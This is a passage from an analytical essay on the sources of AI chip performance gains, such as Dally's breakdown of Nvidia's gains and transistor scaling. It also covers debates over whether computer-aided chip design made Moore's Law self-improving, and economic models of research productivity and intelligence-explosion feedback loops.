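Complex instructions use less energy on overhead per operation. An ordinary instruction performs one multiplication and one addition, which together take 1.5 picojoules. The overhead of fetching the instruction, decoding it and fetching its inputs takes another 30, so each operation uses 31.5 / 2, or about 16 picojoules. In 2017 Nvidia introduced an instruction that multiplies two four-by-four matrices and adds the result to a third, which amounts to 128 operations. The arithmetic takes 110 picojoules and the overhead is still 30,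 so each operation uses 140 / 128, or 1.1 picojoules. That is a 14-fold saving, close to Dally's 12.5, and all of it comes from spreading the overhead over more operations.

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. If a developer prunes a model so that two of every four weights are zero, the chip can skip those weights and finish in half the time. Nvidia doubles the die by joining two chips, each as large as a lithography machine can print, and selling them as one GPU. In a lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally admitted that with this factor the company "kind of cheated a little bit".

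### What the 5,000-fold figure compares

A 4-bit operation does less work than a 32-bit one, since it is less exact. How much less depends on what the model loses. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, propose treating low precision as a reduction in the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns. *1-Bit Wonder* puts the idea in a simple form:

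effective parameters = actual parameters × f(bits)

In *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), f is close to 1 for long formats and falls as the number of bits decreases. As an invented example, if f were 0.8 at 4 bits, a model with ten billion parameters would perform like one with eight billion at full precision. A loss of that size would cancel only a small part of a 32-fold gain. But the loss also depends on how developers use the format. Kumar and colleagues found that shortening the numbers after training does more harm the more data the model was trained on, and eventually additional training data makes the resulting model worse.

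The gain is far smaller when chips are compared on the same kind of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, lists Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra of 2025 at 80 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second. The K20X performed about 4 trillion, 13 years earlier, so the gain is 20-fold. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* finds that 16-bit performance across AI chips grew 36 per cent a year, or about 40-fold in twelve years.

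The 20-fold figure also casts doubt on how Dally divides the 5,000-fold gain. He attributes a factor of 3 to process and a factor of 2 to the doubled die, which together make only 6. If the same arithmetic became 20 times faster, formats, sparsity and matrix instructions contributed a factor of about 250, not the 800 he assigns to them.

The difference arises largely because Dally measures the contribution of process technology by performance per watt. Nvidia counts about 7 billion transistors in the K20X and 208 billion in the B200, nearly 30 times as many. Transistor density has improved much more than energy use, as expected after the end of Dennard scaling. *Defying Moore*, an article on specialised AI chips, gives estimates in which a transistor's area falls to 14 per cent of its earlier value between the 12 nm and 3 nm processes, but its power falls only to 43 per cent.

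There is a good case for Dally's measure, because a chip that can't get rid of its heat can't run all its transistors at full speed. Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff of Princeton University estimated this effect from the datasheets of 1,612 processors and 1,001 GPUs. In their model, a large 5 nm chip could deliver about 1,000 times the throughput of a small 45 nm one, but only about 300 times if it must stay within 800 watts. When power is the limit, energy per operation determines the speed, and process technology has reduced that energy by only about a factor of three.

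Dally puts the improvement in energy efficiency at 1,250-fold, a quarter of the gain in speed, so the newest chip must also draw about four times as much power as the oldest. The second die accounts for a factor of two. The rest came from each die drawing about twice as much power, which is not on his list.

New circuits also take up space on the chip. Shorter number formats need little, since a dozen 8-bit multipliers fit into the area of one 32-bit multiplier, and Nvidia could have used these formats on an old manufacturing process. Matrix instructions need more space, because a chip that finishes 64 multiplications together needs 64 multipliers instead of one, and enough nearby memory to keep them all supplied with data. Dally's energy calculation shows why the new instructions were worth having, but it doesn't count the transistors that made them fast.

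### Why no single share is correct

Even if everyone accepted Dally's factors, the share of the gain credited to process technology would depend on how it was calculated. If Nvidia had made every design change but kept the 2012 process, its chip would have reached a third of its actual speed, so by this method process accounts for 67 per cent of the result. If Nvidia had adopted each new process but kept the old design, the chip would have become three times faster instead of 4,800 times, so process would account for 0.04 per cent of the gain. Measured on a logarithmic scale, process accounts for 13 per cent of the gain.

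All of these measures are valid. The first number is what Nvidia would have lost without better manufacturing, and the second is what manufacturing would have achieved without better design. Logarithmic shares don't depend on the order in which the factors are counted, and unlike the losses in the last column of the table, they add up to 100 per cent. They do depend on which factor is assigned to which cause. With Dally's figures, process and the larger die together account for 21 per cent of the logarithm. Crediting silicon with the 20-fold gain at constant work raises this to 35 per cent, and crediting it with the full rise in the number of transistors raises it to 40. Design and number formats account for more than half in each case, so the premise that growth came from shrinking matter is wrong for peak AI arithmetic since 2012 by any of these measures.

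Peak arithmetic is not the same as useful speed, however. A chip often has to wait for data from memory, and a finer process does not make external memory faster. *Defying Moore* models the speed-up from a new process as:

speed-up = 1 / (b/s_b + c/s_c + l/s_l)

The letters b, c and l are the fractions of running time taken up by memory bandwidth, computation and waiting for small tasks, and each s is the speed-up of that part. For a language model moving from 12 nm to 3 nm, the article uses b = 0.26, c = 0.64 and l = 0.10. Computation becomes 14.5 times faster and the small tasks about 2.6 times faster, while memory bandwidth doesn't change. The new running time is 0.26 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.34 of the original, a speed-up of 2.9. Even infinitely fast computation would have limited the speed-up to about 3.4. The same formula predicted that Nvidia's A100 would train the language model BERT 2.3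 times as fast as its predecessor, and the measured figure was 2.1.

So process technology alone gives about a factor of three here too, though for a different reason from Dally's. The article concludes that design matters more than the newest factory, and describes a specialised 12 nm chip that beats Nvidia's 7 nm and 5 nm chips in simulation but has not been built.

### General processors and fixed tasks

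Makers of general-purpose processors have fewer opportunities of this kind, because their customers' programs need exact numbers and consist of many different small steps. AnandTech's *Hot Chips 31 Keynote Day 1* reports a breakdown that Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, gave in 2019 for processors whose performance doubled every two and a half years. Better process technology supplied 40 per cent of the gain. Design supplied another 40 per cent, through the internal organisation of the processor (17), power management (15) and compilers (8). The remaining 20 per cent came from larger chips (12) and a higher power budget (8). Like Dally's figures, these are a manufacturer's own estimates.

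Design can contribute little to the performance gains of chips specialised for a fixed task. *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) measures design's contribution by dividing a chip's gain in performance by the gain its transistors alone would have produced. This ratio is called the chip specialisation return. Bitcoin mining chips, which calculate the same function repeatedly, became 510 times faster for the same chip area between 2012 and 2016. Better transistors contributed a factor of 307 and design a factor of 1.7, or 8 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

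Computer games gave a similar result. Frame rates improved 13- to 16-fold from 65 nm GPUs to 16 nm ones, but the return on design was between 1.0 and 1.6. These GPUs include Nvidia chips from some of the same years that Dally covers, so the same manufacturer's gains can come nearly all from transistors on one task and mostly from design on another. AI differs because developers were free to change the task. Neural networks can work with low-precision numbers and spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and nobody had yet built chips to take advantage of this. In the chips for image-recognition networks that Fuchs and Wentzlaff examined, the return on design was still rising, by up to a factor of six within a few years.

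### Which design gains can be repeated

Shrinking transistors was unusual because engineers could do it again and again, with nearly the same benefit each time. Design gains seldom repeat like that. In their summary for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, Fuchs and Wentzlaff say that "optimization gains are non-recurring" because there are only so many ways to arrange a given computation on a given number of transistors, and each helps only once. Bitcoin miners gained enormously by moving from ordinary processors to chips built for mining, but almost all progress after that came from better transistors.

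Their numerical forecasts are outdated. They assumed that transistors would stop shrinking at 5 nm, but chipmakers have since gone beyond that. They also expected only another two- to threefold gain in speed for neural networks on reprogrammable chips. However, their reasoning applies well to the largest items on Dally's list.

- Number format has gone from 32 bits to 4, and only two halvings remain before a number is a single bit. *QuEST* (2025) reports stable training with one-bit numbers, but finds the best trade-off at about four.
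- Instruction overhead has fallen to about 11 per cent of the energy in current GPUs, according to Dally's lecture. Removing it altogether would improve efficiency by a factor of 1 / 0.89, or 1.12.
- Sparsity could double speed again if models still worked with three-quarters of their weights at zero.
- Joining more dies can continue for longer, but each one needs its own silicon and power.

Adding more silicon also has a limited effect on FLOP per dollar, which matters to some forecasters. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that launch prices rose by 22.7 per cent a year from 2007 to 2025. At that rate a GPU costs nearly 12 times as much after twelve years, so a 5,000-fold gain per chip over that period is only roughly 430-fold per dollar.

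Nvidia's engineers see more room for improvement than this list suggests. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, the company's account of the 2023 talk, reports that Dally expects the rapid gains to continue, though each generation will need new ideas. One existing idea is to give each small group of numbers its own scale and choose carefully which extreme values to cut off. With this method, Nvidia gets accuracy from 4 bits that Dally compares to that of 6-bit formats. Another idea is to store numbers as logarithms, which would turn multiplication into addition but make addition harder.

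History offers Dally some support. In 1975 Moore wrote off further gains from packing components more cleverly onto a chip, but the gains in AI chips came from other kinds of design that he had no reason to consider. A list of known ideas tends to understate what designers eventually find. Still, Dally's own estimate in 2024 was modest. He expected better sparsity, number formats and data movement to improve efficiency by another factor of ten, which would be exhausted in about four years at the pace of the previous twelve.

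Extending the 5,000-fold curve for another twelve years, with the same gains from process technology and larger dies, assumes a further 800-fold gain from design. Number formats and instructions supplied a factor of 400 in the last 800-fold gain. They could supply a further factor of about 4.5 if each remaining halving of the number of bits doubled speed, as the last one did, and one-bit arithmetic did not reduce quality.

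## Whether software in chipmaking made Moore's Law self-improving

Engineers used computers for much of the work of shrinking transistors and redesigning circuits, and each new generation of chips improved those computers, creating a feedback loop. It is harder to establish how much this loop sped up the doubling, because for decades the tools improved while the research effort and the difficulty of the work also grew.

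### From a written description to a mask

Designers of a digital chip start by writing code that describes what the circuit should do at each clock tick. Logic synthesis software turns this code into a network of standard cells. Placement software positions each cell on the silicon, and routing software finds paths for the wires between the cells. Both are designed to keep the wires short enough for signals to arrive in time.

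No computer can find the best layout for a large chip by trying them all. Ten cells can be arranged in a row in about 3.6 million orders and 20 cells in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and a large chip has many millions of cells. Layout programs therefore use heuristics, rules of thumb that usually produce a good layout. ITRS's *Design* (2001), a chapter of the chip industry's shared technology roadmap, describes process engineers as limited by physical laws and the properties of materials, and developers of design tools as limited by problems too large to solve exactly. Faster computers let the tools search more layouts, but the results don't necessarily improve in proportion.

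Verification means checking that the circuit does what its designers intended before anyone pays for the masks. Checking every case is again infeasible. A circuit with 128 inputs has 2¹²⁸ input combinations, and a machine that tested a billion per second would need about 10²² years. Engineers therefore simulate the cases they think most likely to reveal a mistake. According to ITRS, microprocessor teams in 2001 already had two verification engineers for every designer. Design and verification took months or years, compared with weeks for manufacturing.

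Process engineers use other programs to calculate how doping atoms spread through heated silicon (process simulation) and how current will flow in the resulting transistor (device simulation). A batch of test wafers takes two to three months to process, so ruling out bad options on a computer saves a lot of time. ITRS's *Modeling and Simulation* (2013) counts such simulation among the few methods that make development faster and cheaper. But engineers still have to build and measure the promising options.

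Computational lithography prepares the mask. Light blurs a pattern finer than its wavelength, so lines come out too short and corners too round. Optical proximity correction changes the mask to compensate, for instance by enlarging the ends of lines. Early versions applied fixed rules, while later ones simulate how the mask will print and adjust it until the simulated print matches the design. Inverse lithography works backwards from the desired pattern and can produce masks that look very different from it.

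These corrections are one reason engineers could lower k₁ in the resolution formula. If, for example, an immersion machine's k₁ fell from 0.5 to 0.28, the features it prints would shrink from 72 nm to 40 nm. Density rises with the square of the ratio, so it would increase by a factor of (0.5/0.28)² = 3.2, or about 1.7 doublings, with the same light and lens. Software would account for only part of this gain, since better illumination and coatings also lower k₁.

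Here better computers clearly helped to shrink transistors. In 2006 the trade magazine Solid State Technology published an estimate that calculating the corrections for one advanced chip would take a single processor about 100 years, or 1,000 processors five weeks. Before the 45 nm generation, chipmakers worried that preparing the masks would take too long. Their suppliers coped by using new algorithms and the multi-core processors that earlier progress in chips had provided. But this feedback loop can't continue forever. Even perfect software could only lower k₁ from 0.28 to the minimum of 0.25, which would raise the density of a single exposure by a factor of 1.25.

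### The savings in design cost

The best-known figures on design automation come from the same roadmap. Its contributors estimated what a chip for a portable device cost to design, and what it would have cost if nobody had improved design methods since 1993. The table combines the 2001 figures with those in ITRS's *デザイン* (2005), a Japanese edition, and ITRS's *Design* (2011). The last column divides the higher cost by the lower.

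| Edition | Estimated design cost | Cost without improvements since 1993 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $15 million | $342 million | 23 |
| 2005 | $18 million | $900 million | 50 |
| 2011 | $25.7 million | $7,708 million | 300 |

Without improvements, the cost would have risen 22.5-fold in ten years, doubling every 2.2 years, which is close to the pace of the transistor count. The estimated actual cost rose only 1.7-fold. If these numbers are right, better methods offset nearly all the cost increase from the extra complexity.

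The roadmap's cost estimates need some care. A writer at the industry site Design & Reuse heard from several people that its well-known cost chart used data from one company and a single design. Not every improvement was software, either. The 2001 chart lists placement and routing tools, but also the reuse of finished blocks and the "tall thin engineer", who handles a block all the way from logic to layout. Copying a block from an earlier chip saves labour without requiring a faster computer. Nobody would have paid $7.7 billion to design a chip for a portable device, so without the new methods the company would have designed a simpler one.

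The magazine Electronic Design, which also drew on roadmap data, estimated that design productivity rose roughly eightfold in a decade, doubling every 3.3 years. A transistor count that doubles every two years rises 32-fold in a decade. The roadmap's contributors called this mismatch the design productivity gap, meaning that manufacturers could supply more transistors than designers could put to meaningful use.

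If design software had set the pace of the transistor count, the count could not have run so far ahead of it. Manufacturers can use spare transistors for memory or for copies of the same processor core, which need little new design. Design tools could still matter indirectly, through money. The ITRS chapter called the cost of design the greatest threat to the whole roadmap, because chipmakers can't pay off a new factory if customers have no use for more transistors. Yet it also noted that the industry kept investing far more in process technology than in design technology.

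### The loop according to Kurzweil and Tyler

In *Kurzweil's Law*, Kurzweil (2004) treats chipmaking as one case of a general pattern in which each stage of evolution, biological or technical, uses the products of the previous stage. He notes that engineers moved from paper to design software, and that they assembled the first computers by hand, whereas largely automated factories built them by 2004. He also expects growth to accelerate through a second feedback loop, in which people put more resources into improving computing as it becomes more cost-effective.

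His evidence is the shrinking doubling time of computer speed per dollar. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he writes that it took 90 years to reach the first $1,000 computer that executed a million instructions per second, and that by the time of writing the industry was adding that much speed to a $1,000 computer every day. This comparison is weaker evidence than the doubling times, because large daily gains don't require the doubling time to shrink. With a constant doubling time of one year, a machine that executes about 530 million instructions per second also gains a million instructions per second each day.

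The shorter doubling times would show acceleration, but not which loop caused it. Larger markets and budgets could have shortened the doubling times even if engineers had kept their old computers. Speed per dollar was also doubling decades before anyone used computers for design.

Tyler includes much more in the loop. In the comments under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he grants that Intel's chips have "only minor direct effects on productivity within Intel", but argues that they also help the people who write design software, the makers of other computer parts, and everyone who puts something on the internet that Intel's engineers later use. On this view, Intel's own computers are the wrong thing to measure. Tyler also cites a 1991 lecture in which the biologist Richard Dawkins described computers helping to design computers as "self-feeding co-evolution".

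Tyler may well be right that most of the benefit comes from outside the company, but that would make his claim very hard to test, because we can't compare a world with better computers to one without them. He infers the loop from steady progress, which he thinks wouldn't happen without self-improvement. Growing research budgets could also have produced that progress.

### Intel's engineers with older or newer computers

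In an essay replying to Tyler, Yudkowsky proposed a test. How much later would Intel's next generation of chips arrive if its engineers in 2008 could use only computers of the kind available in 1998? And how much sooner would it arrive if they had computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use the speed but learn nothing from the hardware?

He guessed that the doubling time would go from 18 months to 19 with the old computers and to 17 with the new, because he doubted that computing was what held the engineers back. He did not expect the old computers to return Intel to the absolute rate at which it added transistors in 1998, or the new ones to cut the doubling time to 1.8 months. He had never worked at Intel, and he invited corrections from anyone who had.

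The guess implies an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one per cent.

1. Ten years contain 120/18 = 6.7 doublings, so the engineers get 2^6.7, or about 100 times, more computing power.
2. The doubling time falls from 18 to 17 months, so progress becomes 18/17 = 1.06 times as fast.
3. The elasticity is ln(1.06)/ln(100), or about 0.012.

The older computers give nearly the same value. At 0.012, each doubling of computing power speeds up progress by 0.8 per cent. Half a century of such doublings would increase computing power ten-billion-fold and make progress about a third faster, if nothing else changed. An effect of that size would be almost impossible to find in the historical record.

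Some readers thought the guess was much too low. One commenter argued that nobody could have simulated Intel's newest research chip on 1998 hardware, and that better simulations had made possible the moves from 65 nm to 45 nm and then to 32 nm. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old machines, and that the cost would still be small compared with its income. Another commenter thought the real bottleneck was getting 45 nm and 32 nm circuits to work reliably.

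The most informed reply came from Jed Harris, who had worked at Intel, including two years in process engineering. He thought progress rose almost in proportion to computing power, which would put the elasticity near 1. His main example was the critical path, the slowest chain of circuits on a chip, which limits its clock rate. Engineers find these paths by simulating the physics, and better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. He also described a colleague who worked out how to watch a running chip through an electron microscope, writing much of the software in a flexible but slow language. The colleague used this setup to find the source of manufacturing problems that nobody else could diagnose.

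When Yudkowsky then asked for numbers, Harris gave a more qualified answer. He expected computers from ten years in the future to make the design cycle hundreds of times faster. He had no firm opinion about process development, but he conservatively assumed no effect, because much of that work consists of physical experiments that faster computers would not speed up. Since the manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, he concluded that more computing power would not directly allow more complex chips. He thought Intel would probably use it to try more radical designs, such as chips without a common clock.

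Even Harris's estimate, on his own conservative assumption, gives an elasticity near 1 for the speed of design and near zero for the number of transistors per chip. Faster design could still raise FLOP per dollar, which is the quantity that matters for AI forecasts. Harris did not rule out that faster computers would also speed up process work, and nobody seems to have published a measurement that would settle it.

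### Needed for progress, or setting its pace

The debate often confuses the claim that engineers could not do this without computers with the claim that better computers would let them do it faster. Suppose that a new generation takes 18 months, of which engineers spend 17 thinking, meeting or waiting for wafers, and one waiting for computations to finish. Computers 100 times faster would reduce the total to 17.01 months, almost exactly Yudkowsky's guess, while computers 100 times slower would raise it to 117 months.

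In this invented example, the elasticity is 0.012 for better computers and 0.41 for worse ones. Yudkowsky's guess of 19 months with the old machines therefore doesn't follow from his guess of 17 with the new. He also needs to claim that Intel could make up for slow computers by buying more of them or simplifying the work. Harris doubted this, because programs that run well on many processors are hard to write and harder to change, and few people can do this work. In a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky noted that the largest processor in one Intel family had more than two billion transistors, and he accepted that human engineers needed computer assistance at that point.

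In a comparison with self-improving software, the speedup chip designers get from better computers matters more than the slowdown they would get from worse ones, because a loop accelerates only if each improvement speeds up the next. Chip designers also need electricity, but doubling the supply would not double their output.

The end of Dennard scaling in the mid-2000s provides a rough test, because the speed of single processors rose much more slowly afterwards. If chip engineers had depended on that speed to stay on schedule, growth in transistor density should have slowed soon after. When Yudkowsky asked Harris about this in 2008, Harris replied that engineers had learned to spread well-structured calculations over dozens of processors with little loss, and that he expected Intel to keep up mostly that way. By the measure Soft Machines uses, density kept growing at nearly its old pace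 for about another decade, so the speed of a single processor was not the limit. The test doesn't show whether total computing power was the limit, because computing power kept getting cheaper.

Harris also observed that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. Better tools had roughly offset the harder work, which fits the roadmap's cost estimates and the milder theory in *The Curve of Capability*, where each generation needs twice as much computing to design as the last.

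### Engineers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky contrasted Intel's engineers, who use computers, with imaginary engineers who are themselves software on the chips that their factories make. Let s be the speed of computers and t the time that researchers have worked. In suitable units, Moore's Law is:

s = R(t) = e^t

Human brains run at a constant speed, so the past record looks the same whether t measures calendar time or the time researchers experience. Yudkowsky thinks experienced time is the better choice because chips improve through people's work rather than the mere passage of calendar time.

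Now the researchers run on the chips. Let y be the time that they have experienced. When chips become twice as fast, the researchers live through twice as much time per calendar month, so dy/dt = s. The speed that chips have reached depends on how long the researchers have worked by their own clocks, so s = R(y) = e^y. Together these give:

dy/dt = e^y

Rewriting the equation as e^(−y) dy = dt and integrating both sides gives −e^(−y) = t − C for some constant C, so y = −ln(C − t) and the speed of the chips is 1/(C − t). This speed grows without limit as t approaches C, whereas an ordinary exponential is finite at every date.

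In 2013 Yudkowsky gave the same argument as a sum. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and the total approaches 36 months. The equation gives a shorter total of 18/ln(2), or about 26 months, because the researchers speed up continuously rather than only after each doubling.

If the researchers in this world receive chips from six doublings ahead, they and everything around them run 64 times faster, and progress speeds up by the same factor. The elasticity of progress with respect to chip speed is therefore 1, about 80 times the value implied for Intel's human engineers when they get better computers.

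Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and gave several caveats. Infinite computation in finite time is impossible under known physics, so growth must slow at some point. Chip research also needs experiments and factories, and the equation holds only if robots and sensors speed up as much as the researchers do. If they lag, the rate at which the robots and sensors improve has to replace R. Any obstacle in R also remains. If human engineers would have stalled for ten years, researchers running at 64 times human speed would also stall for ten years of their own time, which is only 57 calendar days. He thought the exercise left out the most important factor, which was better minds rather than just faster ones.

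A defender of Tyler can object that R already includes the help of ever better computers. Human engineers had faster computers each year relative to their own thinking. Engineers who speed up with their chips would see their computers standing still. The objection is correct, and its force depends on the elasticity, here called ε. Suppose that research effort was constant and the doubling time steady. Computers that were s times faster then multiplied the rate of progress by s^ε, and growing difficulty must have divided it by the same factor. If the engineers and their factories also run s times faster, everything happens s times faster, but the difficulty still divides by s^ε. The rate of progress becomes:

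s / s^ε = s^(1−ε)

For any ε below 1, speed still becomes infinite after 26/(1 − ε) months. That is about 26 months at 0.012, hardly later than before, and 52 months at 0.5. At exactly 1, Moore's Law continues at its old pace. So the stronger the loop was in the past, the less progress would accelerate if the engineers ran on chips. Someone who regards Moore's Law as strong self-improvement should therefore expect less extra acceleration from this change than Yudkowsky did. The calculation leaves out growth in the number of researchers, which also helped offset the difficulty.

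Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why his chart continued the same trend past the point where a $1,000 computer was a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that machine superintelligence would keep the trend going. Pressed further, he seemed to suggest that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the machines became better at improving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. He compared this to relying on an observed regularity after changing the behaviour that produced it, a mistake the economist Robert Lucas had warned against. Minds running a million times faster than ours would live through a year every 31 seconds, and it would be odd if they still needed 18 calendar months to produce the next generation of chips.

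His objection also applies to the past. If the feedback loop was strong and the doubling time stayed steady, the difficulty of improving chips must have grown in step with the power of the tools for decades. That would be a coincidence too, unless something kept them in balance.

### What a steady and then slower curve can show

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, treats Moore's Law as the best historical analogy for exponentially growing machine intelligence and draws a sceptical conclusion from it. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he first argues that a literal singularity needs growth faster than any exponential, with a doubling time that shrinks to zero, and that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The doubling time in Yudkowsky's equation does shrink to zero, so Felten would presumably reject the equation as a forecast, as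 Yudkowsky himself did.

In his next blog post at Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, Felten argues that even fast exponential growth need not be explosive. Computing power grew by 60 per cent a year, ten-billion-fold in all, but changed human life gradually. He thinks efforts to turn computing power into things people value have sharply diminishing returns.

His example is chess. Players' strength is measured in Elo points, and someone with 100 points more than the opponent should collect 64 per cent of the available points. The ratings of chess programs rose along a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, although both hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. Felten asks what would happen if designing machines were like chess. Let I be the intelligence of a machine. If its performance at designing better machines rises only with the logarithm of I, then:

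dI/dt is proportional to log(I)

The solution grows roughly like T × log(T), where T is the time elapsed. Between T = 10 and T = 20 it grows by a factor of 2.6, compared with 2 for a straight line and about 1,000 for a quantity that doubles with every unit of time. This is the same kind of feedback that Yudkowsky describes, with much weaker returns. Yudkowsky himself had made the general point that running the researchers on their own chips produces an explosion only if R rises steeply enough.

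Readers objected that the straight line depends on the scale. In a later post, collected in Freedom to Tinker's *Archives for January 2018* (2018), Felten agrees that anyone can turn linear growth into exponential growth by exponentiating the measure. Programs gained about 50 Elo points a year, and 120 points double the odds of winning, so one could also say that the odds of beating a fixed opponent doubled every 2.4 years. He defends Elo as the natural measure because chess officials adopted it long before the debate about AI, and the US federation spaces its classes of players evenly along it. He adds that progress will soon level off on either scale, since perfect play would rate around 3,600 and the best program may already be at 3,500.

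His defence is reasonable for chess, but it doesn't carry over easily to chip design. Nobody has an agreed scale for how good a computer is at designing computers, so halving the design time might count as one step or as a doubling. Felten says we can't know whether machine design resembles chess, though he finds it very plausible, and he puts the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion. The placement problem gives him some support, because a tool that searches so many layouts by brute force must get diminishing returns. Heuristics can do better, but experiments would have to show how much.

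Felten's equation implies that if computers had driven Moore's Law with logarithmic returns, the number of transistors would have grown only slightly faster than linearly. It grew exponentially, so either the returns were better than in chess, or something other than computers drove most of the growth. Yudkowsky uses the same fact against sceptics of an intelligence explosion. He thinks that if improvements became harder quickly enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers would not have achieved exponential growth either. But that holds only if research effort stayed roughly constant, and he notes in the same paper that Intel invested exponentially more researcher hours and money over time.

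A simplified equation shows how different causes could have produced the same curve:

rate of progress = research effort × computing power^ε / difficulty

From a steady doubling time, we can infer only that the right-hand side stayed constant. That could have happened if ε was near zero and effort kept up with difficulty, or if ε was large and difficulty grew much faster.

The slowdown of chips doesn't settle how strong the loop is either. Suppose, as round numbers, that engineers gain 1,000 times more computing power while the doubling time lengthens from two years to seven, the pace of imec's plan. The rate of progress then falls by a factor of 3.5. With an elasticity of 0.012, the extra computing power should have raised the rate by 9 per cent, so difficulty must have outgrown effort by a factor of 3.8. With an elasticity of 0.5, that factor is about 110. The slowdown is therefore compatible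 with a strong loop, but only if the work became much harder. It does rule out a loop strong enough to keep Moore's Law accelerating, or even steady, whatever the physical obstacles.

One plausible reason tools and difficulty might have stayed in balance is that the industry treated Moore's Law as a schedule. Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to meet expectations while the difficulty rose unevenly. A company that does this can use better tools to save money instead of finishing early. The doubling time would then stay at two years whether ε was large or small, and the tools would affect the budget instead. The roadmap's estimates of design cost fit this pattern, though they cover only design.

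Yudkowsky points out that someone at Intel would have had to make such decisions, but he saw no easy way to check this from public data. It would help to know how much chipmakers spent on computing compared with wages and factories, and whether those with more computing power finished a new process sooner. Without such figures, Yudkowsky's 0.012 is still a guess from outside the industry, and Harris's near-proportional estimate rests on his impressions as a former insider.

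The elasticity may also have changed. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers* reports that density began to fall short of doubling with each manufacturing generation in 2008, and proposes making up the difference through better design. Harris expected faster computers to bring their largest gains in design. If chipmakers rely more on design, their progress could depend more on computing power, even while that progress slows.

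## The research effort and money behind the trend

If chips became harder to improve while the doubling time stayed the same, something must have made up for the difficulty, and the obvious candidate is money. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. On this account, the curve stayed exponential because the industry kept adding researchers, without chips having to contribute to their own improvement.

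### Counting the researchers

The figure of 18 is based on research spending rather than a head count. In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of manufacturing equipment. They divided each year's total by the average income of American men with a college degree. The result is the number of such people the money could have hired, so spending on laboratory equipment and test wafers counts too. Dividing by pay also partly corrects for differences in talent, since less able recruits earn less and add less to the total.

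Much of this research had nothing to do with packing transistors closer together, so the economists used patents to estimate the unrelated share. Semiconductors accounted for 75 per cent of Intel's patents in 1970 and 8 per cent by 2010.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures output by the number of transistors on a processor, which it assumes grew by a steady 35 per cent a year, continuously compounded, from 1971 to 2014. At that rate the number doubles every two years. Research effort grew by 6.8 per cent a year over the same period, so progress per researcher fell by a factor of 18.

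### The research equation

The calculation rests on an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × effort^λ / A^β

A is the level of the technology, here the number of transistors per chip, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more people work at once. It is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder as the technology advances. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use the ratio of the two as the returns to research:

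r = λ/β

When A grows at a constant rate, the right-hand side must also be constant, so effort^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β. That means λ × (growth of effort) = β × (growth of A). Rearranging gives:

r = λ/β = growth of A / growth of effort = 35/6.8 ≈ 5

The ratio doesn't depend on λ alone, so duplicated work would not change it. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, which makes β about 0.2.

When λ = 1, r is also the number of times the transistor count doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, meaning all the research done so far. Multiplying both sides of the equation by A^β and integrating over time shows that A^β is proportional to cumulative research, so A is proportional to cumulative research^(1/β), or cumulative research^r. At r = 5, doubling cumulative research doubles the transistor count five times, a 32-fold gain.

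Few technologies have improved as much in response to research as semiconductors. For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4, which gives an r of about 0.3. Yet output per researcher fell faster in semiconductors than in the economy overall. Bloom and colleagues attribute this to how fast the industry expanded its research. Demand for better chips grew so quickly that companies kept hiring researchers even as each one achieved less.

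### How falling productivity fits with a high r

Each doubling of the transistor count reduces a researcher's productivity by about 13 per cent (2^(−0.2) ≈ 0.87). In the two years that a doubling took, the industry increased its research effort by about 14 or 15 per cent. This increase offsets the loss (0.87 × 1.15 ≈ 1), so the next doubling also takes two years.

Now imagine that doubling a technology's performance also doubled the research effort devoted to it, as it might if the technology did the research. Progress would become 2 × 0.87 = 1.74 times as fast after the first doubling, and would continue to accelerate. In the equation, effort is then proportional to A:

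growth rate of A = θ × A^λ / A^β = θ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A whenever λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is greater than 1. This is Yudkowsky's equation for engineers who run on their own chips, with rising difficulty added. An r of 5 is well above 1, even though productivity per researcher fell 18-fold.

The historical record shows how fast chip research got harder while people did it, so it doesn't show that chips were close to an explosion. The researchers came from universities, and their number rose by a seventh with each doubling of the transistor count. Sales of better chips helped pay them, but this financial feedback was far weaker than the feedback would be if the product itself did research. We can't learn from chip data whether AI systems could do that, or what r is for AI software.

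The same equation does put a limit on the older feedback loop, in which better computers helped engineers to design better ones. Let ε again be the elasticity of progress with respect to computing power, and assume that computing power grew in proportion to A. The help from computers then multiplies progress by A^ε, and the measured β of 0.2 is what remains of the difficulty after that help:

measured β = true β − ε

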